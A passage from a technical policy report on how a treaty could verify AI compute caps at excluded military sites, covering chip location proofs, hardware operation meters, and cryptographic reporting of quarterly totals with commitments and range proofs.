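The host state could make three claims about the chips' location. No published design covers military sites excluded from inspection, so the comparison below is an inference from how the timing works.

| Claim in the report | What the verifier learns about the site | What the host state could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are inside one named region | The general area of the enclave | A second site in the same region |
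| The chips are inside one of N declared regions | Only the list of regions | A second site in any of the regions, and moves between them |
| The chips are close to a sealed beacon | The enclave's position, at least for whoever installed the beacon | A move of the beacon together with the chips |

The simplest claim is that the chips are in one particular region, since a single landmark can support it. Claiming that they are in one of several regions hides which one. Each region would have its own landmark, and the landmarks could use a group signature, a digital signature that shows some member of a group signed without showing which. But ten circular regions, each 200 km across, would cover about 314,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Poland. The verifier also could not match a compute total to a particular site, so a claim about several regions suits a cap on all excluded enclaves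 together better than a cap on each one.

A beacon would locate the chips far more precisely. Inspectors would visit once, perhaps before the chips arrived, to install a sealed device inside the building or at the perimeter and record its position. The chips would then prove that they were close to the device. IAPS did not pursue short-range technologies like this for export controls because they require equipment in every data centre. It said they would be of little use without an existing agreement to install that equipment, which a treaty could provide.

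### What a beacon would have to measure

Light covers 100 metres and back in 0.67 microseconds. To place a chip within 100 metres, the beacon must time the round trip to better than a microsecond, and every microsecond of unexplained delay adds 150 metres to the chip's possible distance. A normal reply across a data-centre network takes tens of microseconds, mostly in software and switches. If the verifier could not account for 20 microseconds, the chip might be 3 km away. Signing the reply takes even longer. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, most AI accelerators cannot run the location protocol themselves, so the server's main processor has to relay their signed messages, which adds another delay.

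A cryptographic technique called distance bounding keeps the slow signature out of the timed part. The chip first picks a secret string of random bits and sends the beacon a commitment that prevents it from changing the string later. The beacon then sends random bits one at a time. The chip combines each with the next bit of its string and returns the result, which a simple circuit can do in nanoseconds. Afterwards the chip reveals the string and signs a record of the whole exchange. A distant chip could meet the deadline only by answering before each bit arrived, and its chance of guessing 40 bits in a row is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. At a microsecond per bit, all 8,000 chips could finish the timed part in about a third of a second. But the circuit would have to be on the accelerator or right beside it, so this would require new hardware.

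A strict limit on reply time would defeat a simple relay. If the host state ran a fibre from the beacon to a secret hall 5 km away, each round trip would take 50 microseconds longer, and the beacon would reject the replies. The relay would go undetected if the limit were as long as a millisecond.

A better relay would put a helper device next to the beacon. If the distant chip could pass its secret bits to the helper in advance, the helper could answer on time and the chip could supply the signature later. The chip's hardware must therefore keep those bits inside until the exchange ends. A host state that had extracted the chip's key could complete the whole exchange without the chip.

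Better timing does not help if the host state moves the beacon. If the state digs it up and takes it to the secret hall along with the chips, every chip is still within 100 metres of the beacon and every measurement is correct, but the position the inspectors recorded is wrong. Motion sensors, a concrete base and a seal that breaks on removal would make this harder, but the verifier would have to trust them for years without a visit.

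A satellite receiver in the beacon would provide only limited evidence of the beacon's location, because it calculates the position of its antenna. The unsigned proposal suggests using the authenticated signals of Galileo, the European navigation system, which are hard to forge. But the host state could leave the antenna at the old site and run 5 km of fibre to the beacon, which would then compute the old position with its clock 25 microseconds slow. To detect this delay, the beacon would need an independent clock that stayed accurate to within a few microseconds between checks.

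### Tools against smugglers in late 2026

The location tools that exist, or that legislators want, are meant to keep American chips out of China. In 2024 IAPS judged that a software-only system would be feasible soon, would need several dozen landmarks at most, and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

NVIDIA launched something similar, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install the software to monitor their chips, and it estimates each chip's location from data the GPUs report and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has confirmed it can show which country a chip is in.

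The software was optional at first and still is for many customers. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require the tool at all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

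The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, say the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The checks would not necessarily have to use timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which regular on-site audits could also qualify as a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exported chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The same objection applies to location checks on a fixed schedule.

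Industry and legislators disagree about whether the technology is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him that chip tracking is feasible. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

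Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An advocate of AI regulation put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). On 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*,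 2026).

### When the adversary is a state

IAPS classifies adversaries by their resources and by how much they fear discovery. It puts the harder cases of treaty verification in the most demanding class, which requires "provably secure" software or hardware. It also acknowledges that even the best delay-based methods will not always work against capable adversaries. A host state would have an intelligence agency's resources, but it would probably still want to avoid getting caught, because exposure could end the agreement.

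Several safeguards that work against smugglers depend on a friendly government. Investigators can ask internet providers which route a signal took, but a host state can give orders to its own providers. Fleet Intelligence runs on machines the customer controls, so a state that wanted to deceive the verifier could alter what the software sends. The risk of losing its chip supply if it cheats applies to a company but not to a state that makes its own chips.

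A registry of where each chip belongs is one of the strongest measures against smuggling, because it is hard to make a chip in South Africa look as though it is in Canada. IAPS thinks a cheat would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of their real location. That may be difficult for a smuggler, but a host state can put its secret site in the same region as its declared one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat states as adversaries from the start. They like location attestation because it may reveal only a chip's general location. But anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its position, so they think the method probably requires more tamper-resistant chips. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key. Their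 method recognized up to 100% of GPUs, though only in small-scale tests. Either approach would also have to overcome political resistance, since Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain tracking functions.

Location checks designed to catch chip smugglers rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and this limit applies equally to states. To use it, the verifier needs a landmark it controls, a live connection to the site and a chip whose key has not been extracted. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras, but an excluded site does not allow either. A beacon on the perimeter fence might be an acceptable compromise, because inspectors could return to check its position and seal without going inside.

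## How the hardware would count operations

Enclave 07's reported total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has to come from a meter, because the chip count and location don't show how much computing the chips did. Today's AI chips already count many of their own operations to help programmers find slow code, but none appears to sign a running total that an outsider could check.

### Choosing what to count

The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, which are each stored as 16 binary digits. The chip can process 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, about twice as fast, with a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations a second. An hour at full speed therefore adds about twice as much to a plain count of operations if the site uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

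The parties could remove this difference by weighting each operation by its bit length divided by 16, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. They could also count chip-hours instead of operations, multiplying the number of chips by the hours each one ran.

| Unit | One H100 for an hour at full speed, 16-bit | The same hour, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain operations | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ |
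| Operations weighted by bit length | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip-hours | 1 | 1 |

Whether weighting is fair depends on how much lower precision degrades training. If training in 8 bits works nearly as well, a weighted cap lets the host state do almost twice as much useful training under the same limit. If it works much worse, operations that achieved little still count in full toward the site's limit under a plain count. A verifier worried about loopholes would probably prefer the plain count.

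The definition also has to cover integer operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second paper in the flexHEG series, gives the H100's 8-bit speed for integer arithmetic. Integer operations are not floating-point operations, so a treaty that literally capped FLOP would let a site run models in 8-bit integers without adding anything to its total.

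Another factor of two comes from how chips do matrix arithmetic. They usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in one step, called a multiply-accumulate. The 989 trillion figure counts each of these steps as two operations. A meter that counted each step as one would halve the reported total, even if no one had tampered with it.

### A ceiling from chip-hours

Chip-hours are much easier to measure than operations, since the meter needs only a clock. They also give an upper limit on the work done, because no chip can exceed its peak speed:

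total operations ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second.

The meter would record nothing about the workload except how long the chips ran. The ceiling calculated from that time may be far above the number of operations actually performed. If Enclave 07's chips ran for 5.8 million chip-hours, about a third of the quarter, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would have performed the 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the specimen report, which is under the cap of 10²⁵. But the ceiling calculated from their chip-hours would be 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice the cap. If the verifier had to assume that the work might have been in 8 bits, the ceiling would rise to 4.2 × 10²⁵.

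A site that did 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, and had to prove its compliance this way, could therefore use only a fifth of its allowance. The host state might accept that if the cap were generous, and the parties would then avoid the harder problem of measuring arithmetic.

Clock cycles would be a safer unit than hours. A chip's circuits work in step with a signal that ticks more than a billion times a second, and the hardware limits how many operations the chip can complete per tick, or cycle. A host state could get around a limit on hours by running its chips faster than their rated speed, but the number of cycles would rise with the speed. Petrie's first licensing design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), uses cycles and notes that all AI chips can track them.

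### Counters already on the chip

A performance counter is a small circuit that counts how often a particular event happens inside a chip. According to Ansari, citing an analysis by the research organization RAND, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links to other devices. O'Gara and colleagues also list uptime, energy and multiply-accumulates among the quantities a chip could meter. They suggest tracking several at once, so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

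The meter could calculate the number of operations by counting instructions, if it stores how much arithmetic each type of instruction involves. For example, an instruction to multiply two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers requires 4,096 multiply-accumulates, or 8,192 FLOP. The meter could count these instructions and multiply the total by 8,192, without reading any of the numbers in the blocks.

To use these counters to measure compute for a treaty, NVIDIA would need to write new firmware that reads them often, adds the results to a total in memory that survives a loss of power, and puts that total in the report that the chip signs with its attestation key. The signature would then cover the total, just as it already covers the firmware measurements.

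Petrie's firmware design illustrates part of this, though it is meant to stop unlicensed use and reports no total. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, a number of clock cycles and a licence ID. The chip checks that the licence is valid and unused, then adds the cycles to an allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same arrangement with budgets in FLOP. A chip that had used up its budget would shut down or slow severely until a regulator or treaty body renewed the budget.

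Adapting existing counters is the cheapest option because the circuits already exist. Ansari also considers it the weakest against an adversary, since engineers designed the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Anyone able to change the firmware could probably alter the reading too.

A second difficulty is that performance counters can reveal what a program is doing. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists them among the threats that the chip's confidential mode has to address. For a treaty, the counters would have to keep working in that mode, but only the trusted firmware could be allowed to read them. The firmware would also have to release only a quarterly sum, to keep the timing of jobs secret.

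### Thousands of small meters

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building the control into the silicon. Each chip would contain up to 10,000 tiny circuits called security blocks, spread among its ordinary logic. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as part of an addition or routing data left or right, but only while it had permission.

A block works like a prepaid electricity meter:

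1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block carries out reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops and the chip's results become faulty.

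The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

A block that routes data counts the pieces of data it has routed, but the count doesn't show whether they belong to a language model or a weather forecast. Each block stores its remaining allowance and has the issuer's public key wired into its circuit. In the main design it holds no secret key, which Petrie presents as a security advantage because a thief has nothing to extract. But without a secret key, the block cannot give the verifier a signed report of how much work it has done.

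If the verifier issued the licences, it could instead get a total from its own records by adding up the allowances it had granted. The enclave could not have done more work than those allowances permitted, and the site would not have to report any figure for operations. Petrie leaves open who should issue licences but mentions the members of an international agreement as one possibility. This arrangement would give foreign parties a say over whether military chips run at all.

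Converting allowances into FLOP would be difficult, however, because the amount of arithmetic that accompanies one routing decision or one addition varies between programs. The verifier would have to assume the highest possible ratio, which would produce another ceiling above the true total. Some blocks would also use up their allowances before others, depending on which parts of the chip a program used most.

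Licensing every block separately would also mean transferring a lot of data. With 10,000 blocks on each of 8,000 chips, one round of licences for Enclave 07 involves 80 million nonces, or about 1.3 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A courier could carry that on a memory stick, but it is far more data than the few numbers in the aggregate report, and it all looks random.

Petrie also sketches blocks that share a secret key with the licence issuer, as a precaution in case someone breaks the public-key method. These blocks could in principle authenticate a meter reading, but adding one would require a new design.

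### A processor that watches the chip

The designers of flexHEGs call the monitoring processor the guarantee processor. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description, listed performance counters among its possible inputs, along with an "accelerator interlock" that instructions would have to pass through before the chip could run them. Petrie and Aarne develop both ideas. Their guarantee processor is a small computer inside the flexHEG's secure enclosure, with an open design and its own clock and keys.

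What it can see depends on where it sits:

- **On the AI chip.** It would have the best access, and an attacker would find it hardest to alter the signals it received. The chip's manufacturer would have to build it in.
- **In the network card.** It would observe traffic between servers and could read the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne think this is the most promising option for outside developers, because a data centre can swap the card for one from another maker.
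- **In a spare expansion slot.** It would be easy to install, but a skilled attacker might feed it false memory contents. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently prevents such devices from reading the GPU's memory.

The last problem is awkward for a treaty because the mode that lets a chip prove its identity would also prevent the guarantee processor from measuring the chip's work. NVIDIA could presumably make an exception for an approved processor, but nobody else could.

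A guarantee processor in the network card would also miss traffic on the direct links between neighbouring GPUs. On an H100, these links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the route to the wider network. Reading the GPU's memory might make up for some of the missed traffic.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to estimate the work a single accelerator does. The guarantee processor could read the performance counters, scan the programs the accelerator runs, or infer the amount of work from power use. It could also require the developer to declare each operation. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes 2 × 8,192³ FLOP, or about 1.1 trillion, so a list of declared multiplications is easy to convert into a total.

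The guarantee processor would test the declarations by redoing a random part of each calculation. Checking one of the 67 million entries in that matrix product takes only 16,384 FLOP. This can show that the accelerator did what the developer declared, but not that it did nothing else in between. To rule out undeclared work, the guarantee processor has to monitor every instruction that enters the chip, or compare the declarations with an independent measure such as the number of clock cycles.

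Keeping the full list of declarations for a quarter would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one accelerator produces about 10 kilobytes of these records a second, which over 90 days comes to 78 gigabytes per chip, or 620 terabytes for Enclave 07. The list would also be unwelcome at a military site because it would describe the site's work in detail. A guarantee processor that only had to report a total could add each operation to a running count and delete the record.

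The hardware would count operations and sign the total with its own key. Unlike the H100's firmware, the counting software would be open to inspection by both governments.

### Adding up the work of many chips

Accelerators working on the same job constantly exchange partial results, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends back its own result, labeled with the 3,000 FLOP used to produce it. If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 FLOP, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

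Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip's interlock keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

1. Before a job, the operator turns the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memory, then restarts them.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new random session ID and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches its whole log, which lists session IDs and the FLOP recorded for each.
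4. The receiving interlock adds any session IDs that are new to it. Where it already has an entry, it keeps whichever count is higher.

In the example, A's log now contains "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which adds up to 3,000. If A does another 500 operations and sends the result to B, B changes its entry for A to 2,500. The total becomes 3,500, with no operation counted twice.

Each log entry has 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so the log of an 8,000-chip job would be only about 224 kilobytes. The count needs more than the usual 8 bytes because an 8-byte counter that went up by one for every operation would overflow after about five hours on an H100 at full speed.

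An accelerator might send its log at the start of a long message and then keep computing, so the log would be out of date by the end. The interlock therefore adds a margin for operations still to come and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The margins don't accumulate across messages, because the receiver keeps the highest count for each chip instead of adding the counts together.

A developer could still cheat by splitting one large job in two and bringing in the first half's results as "outside data", which carries no FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. They propose either having an auditor approve outside data or delaying its use. If the system stopped every job at 10²⁶ FLOP and made developers wait three months to reuse the results, a job of 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

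These methods measure how much computation went into a particular output, such as a trained model. The aggregate report is simpler because it needs only the amount of computation that a site performed in a quarter. A device in the enclave could take one signed reading from each registered chip and add them up, in the same way that it counts the chips. It would not need to track what the chips sent to each other. Laundering would not help the host state either, because the total would include both halves of a divided job if they ran in the same quarter.

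The logs could still serve as a check. If B's log shows that A had performed at least 2,000 FLOP by some point, and A later reports only 1,500 for the same session, something has turned A's meter back.

The example also doesn't address the hardest part, which is counting operations accurately on each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock already has an accurate count for its own accelerator, and their protocol only combines those counts. If the local counts are wrong, the total will be wrong by the same amount.

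### Where the total would go wrong

Even without tampering, each design would miscount in some circumstances. The entries below are inferences from how the designs work.

| Event | Existing counters | Petrie's security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside the meter's view | Too low if it uses circuits with no counter | Too low if a route through the chip avoids every block | Too low if instructions reach the chip by another path |
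| Restart | Too low unless firmware has saved the reading | Too high, because the unused allowance vanishes | Too low unless the report includes every earlier session |
| Failed board | Too low if nobody can recover the reading | Too high by the unused allowance | Too low if the log is lost with the board |

Petrie proposes to address work the meter can't detect by auditing the chip's layout and making sure that several blocks control every route. An excluded enclave also contains ordinary processors, which none of these meters cover. They are slow at AI arithmetic compared with accelerators, so the uncounted compute would normally be small, but a site with very many of them would need a separate limit.

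Restarts are a bigger danger because they are easy to cause. If the meter loses its reading when the power goes off, a host state can erase the record of a quarter's work by cutting the power on the last day. The flexHEG protocol begins by setting the count to zero, which is sensible for a single training run but not for a quarterly total. A meter could save its reading once a minute and, after each restart, add a minute's worth of operations at peak speed to cover any unsaved work. With one restart a day, this would add less than 0.1% of what the chip could have done over the quarter. If a host state restarted its chips every 30 seconds to avoid the meter, the meter would record more work than the chips had done.

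Replaced boards need a similar rule. In the earlier example, 60 of Enclave 07's chips failed during the quarter. If all their readings were lost, and they had done no more computation than the average chip at the site, the report would miss less than 1% of the true total. But a host state could run 60 chips at full speed for the whole quarter and then claim that they had broken and their readings were lost. That would hide 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 5% of the cap. The agreement could treat every unreadable chip as though it had run at peak speed since its last reading, which would give the site a reason to take readings often. If the guarantee processor is on a separate board, technicians could move it from a busy chip to an idle one, so the enclosure has to tie the processor to its chip.

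Training can legitimately repeat work, which increases the total. It alternates between a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to improve the model and takes about twice as much computation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and repeat the forward pass to recover them, so the job takes four units of work instead of three. Any hardware meter would count the fourth unit, as it would count jobs that crashed and restarted. This is correct for a cap on total compute, provided that negotiators set the cap using metered totals rather than estimates based on model size.

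Military sites also use accelerators for non-AI work, such as forecasting weather or simulating airflow over a missile. The host state might ask to exclude those jobs from the count, but the meter would then have to distinguish them from AI work. Ansari reports that the available classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but that they have been tested mainly with cooperative users and not systematically against anyone trying to disguise training. Petrie and Aarne add that an operator who knows how the classifier works can keep changing a forbidden job until it passes. Counting everything is safer, even if the cap then has to be higher to allow for non-AI work.

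### How far away such a meter is

In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades of readiness, which means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari favours adapting existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The second recommendation depends on how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip if all the chip's traffic had to pass through it, which no published work has measured.

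Ansari cites a timeline of 18 months to 4 years of development by leading chip firms, followed by another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. If the firms began in early 2027, the chips would be widespread sometime between the middle of 2032 and early 2035. The estimate comes from work by Aarne and two co-authors. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gives the 18 months to 4 years as only the time needed to give chips adequate hardware security, particularly against tampering. Building a meter that counted correctly would be additional work, though perhaps the easier part.

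Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting existing chips could take only two to four years if it proved straightforward. Neither figure fits an excluded enclave well, because armed forces often keep equipment long after commercial users have replaced it. A military site might still be running chips without meters in the late 2030s unless the agreement required it to retire or refit them.

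The nearest thing to a prototype is an early flexHEG. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says that developers demonstrated it in November 2024, the same month flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, from which operations can be estimated indirectly. The blog post, which looks ahead from early 2026, reports that no flexHEG projects were active and that progress seemed to have stalled, because hardware security costs a lot and brings in little revenue. There appears to be no public prototype from 2025 or 2026 that counts an accelerator's operations and signs the total.

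## How the total leaves the site without revealing the work

Suppose that every chip in Enclave 07 has an accurate meter. When the quarter ends on 31 March, the site holds 8,000 readings, and the host state wants to release their sum or something even less informative. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for an excluded military site, but proposals for ordinary data centres and for nuclear treaties supply most of the steps:

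1. Each chip closes its count for the quarter and signs it together with the verifier's nonce.
2. A summing device inside the enclave checks the signatures, adds the counts, writes the result into a fixed form and signs the form.
3. The host state's security officers read the form, redo the sum on their own computer and confirm that the message contains nothing else.
4. The message leaves through a link that carries data in only one direction, or in a courier's bag.
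5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the period, and compares the result with the cap.

The host state has to read the message before it leaves, so the summing device should sign it but not encrypt it. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on the same problem for sensors that would monitor a nuclear test ban from inside the other side's territory. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why a secret key shared by the sensor and the foreign government would be inadequate. The host country could forge messages if it had the key in advance, so it would get the key only after each message had gone, too late to stop a leak. With a public key, the host country can check every message before forwarding it but cannot forge one.

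### Adding numbers the verifier cannot see

In this procedure the verifier has to trust a summing device in a building it cannot enter. A cryptographic commitment can remove that need. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides a number but stops its author from changing the number later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests commitments for AI companies that want to fix a record of their training data without publishing it. Here, each chip would sign a commitment to its count instead of the count itself:

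C = g^x h^r

In this formula, x is the count, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values written into the agreement. The arithmetic uses a mathematical group where multiplying is easy but working back from a result to the exponents is infeasible. Every possible count has some r that would give the same C, so the commitment alone does not reveal the count, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A military that wants to keep its secrets for decades would value that.

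The commitments are also additively homomorphic, which means that anyone can add the hidden numbers by multiplying the commitments:

C₁ × C₂ × … × C₈₀₀₀ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈₀₀₀) h^(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈₀₀₀)

If three chips have counts of 5, 7 and 4, for example, the product of their commitments is a commitment to 16. The verifier can do the multiplication without learning the individual counts or the total. It can also see that it has received one commitment from each registered chip, so the host state cannot lower the total by leaving out the busiest ones.

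The verifier could also add compute to the hidden total for chips that did not respond. If the agreement treats each of the 100 such chips in the earlier example as having run at peak speed all quarter, the verifier multiplies the product by g raised to the power of 7.7 × 10²³. This raises the hidden total from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, still under the cap.

Commitments would also preserve a record, because a commitment signed in March fixes the March count. If a dispute arose two years later, the host state could open the commitment for one chip or one quarter by revealing x and r. The verifier would then know that nobody had changed the figure since March, but not whether the meter had been right.

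Researchers have tested a similar idea for nuclear arsenals. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs that a state's holdings comply with a treaty. Each proof is 384 bytes and takes less than 25 milliseconds to verify. At 10,000 updates a day, the stored record would reach about 22.3 gigabytes over 30 years. Enclave 07's chips would produce only 8,000 commitments a quarter, so data volume should not be an obstacle.

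### Proving that the total is under the cap

The verifier now has a commitment to the total but cannot open it. A range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two limits, would show that the total is within the cap.

Suppose the chips count in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the cap is 10 billion units and Enclave 07's total is 8.3 billion. The verifier divides g^(10 billion) by the product of the commitments, which gives a commitment to the unused allowance of 1.7 billion. The host state proves that this hidden number is at least zero and less than 2⁶⁴. If the site had exceeded the cap, the unused allowance would be negative. Negative numbers wrap around in this arithmetic, like an odometer turned back past zero, so the result would be far larger than 2⁶⁴ and the proof would fail.

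Older range proofs write the hidden number in binary and prove that each digit is 0 or 1, and their length grows in proportion to the number of digits. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) found a much shorter form in *Bulletproofs*, with 2 log₂(n) + 9 elements for a number of n binary digits. For 64 digits, that is 21 elements, or roughly 700 bytes. They designed it for cryptocurrencies, where a payer has to prove that a transaction creates no money without revealing the amount.

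Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* page notes that many of the competing proofs, called SNARKs, are quicker to verify, but they need a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters. A party that kept certain secrets from that process could forge proofs, so two rival governments would have trouble agreeing on who should run it. Bulletproofs avoid the problem because the parties can derive g, h and the other parameters from something neither side chose, such as the digits of π.

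### A figure, a blurred figure or a pass

With a range proof, the verifier learns only that the total is within the permitted range. The parties could instead release the exact total, or the total with random noise added.

Statistical agencies add noise to totals so they can publish them without exposing individuals, and differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much to add. It requires that no published result be more than e^ε times as likely with the hidden activity as without it. The parties choose ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a rival that thought a surge was 50% likely could become at most 73% sure of it.

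Suppose the host state wants to hide whether Enclave 07 spent one week at full speed, perhaps to prepare for an operation. In that week its 8,000 chips could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and sets the distribution's scale to the size of the hidden activity divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With ε = 1, that is about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 68% of the cap of 10²⁵.

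| Output | Honest site at 8.3 × 10²⁴ | Cheating site at 1.5 × 10²⁵ | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | Passes | Fails | How much the site computed each quarter |
| Total with noise that hides a week | Appears to fail 35% of the time | Appears to pass 18% of the time | A rough level, which becomes clearer over the years |
| Pass or fail | Passes | Fails | Only whether the site was within its cap |

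The parties would abandon a test within a year if it accused an honest state of cheating in one of every three quarters. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may already be hard to tell from statistical noise when verification relies on sampling and approximation, and here the parties would be adding noise deliberately.

To hide a surge, the noise has to be about as large as the surge. Enclave 07's cap equals only 15 days at full speed, so no noise setting can both hide a busy week and test the cap properly. Hiding a single day is more realistic, but it needs a standard deviation of about 10% of the cap, and the honest site would then appear to fail in about 4% of quarters. Pooling sites would reduce the noise needed relative to the cap. If 20 similar enclaves shared a cap of 2 × 10²⁶, a standard deviation of only 3.4% of the shared cap would hide a busy week at any one of them,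 though not a surge at all 20 together, which might happen in a war.

Nuclear inspectors have used the pass-or-fail approach. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead behind an information barrier and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result.

The pass reveals little only if the verifier cannot choose the limit. If it could test a different limit each time, it could keep halving the possible range, and seven answers would locate the total to within 1% of the site's maximum. The agreement therefore has to fix the cap in advance. A pass also gives no warning that a site is nearing its cap, since a site at 99% of the cap gets the same result as an idle one. The most promising compromise is probably to pair the pass with a cryptographic commitment to the exact total, which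 the host state would open only in a dispute.

### What a year of totals gives away

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that agreements may still have to cover that work.

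Several consecutive totals reveal more than a single total, even though a total seems harmless compared with a model or a data set. The figures below are invented and based on 90-day quarters.

| Quarter | Chips | Total FLOP | Share of maximum | What a rival might suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | Normal use |
| 2 | 8,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% | A long outage, a sabotage attempt that worked, or a change of mission |
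| 3 | 8,000 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 16% | A backlog, or preparation for an operation |
| 4 | 12,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 11% | An expansion, with much of the new capacity held in reserve |

None of these readings is certain, but a rival would compare the table with other information. It could check the second-quarter figures against reports of a fire at a substation, or the third-quarter figures against troop movements. After a few years it would know the site's usual pattern and could notice departures from it. The chip counts alone would show how fast the military was building up its AI forces, and which bases were most worth attacking.

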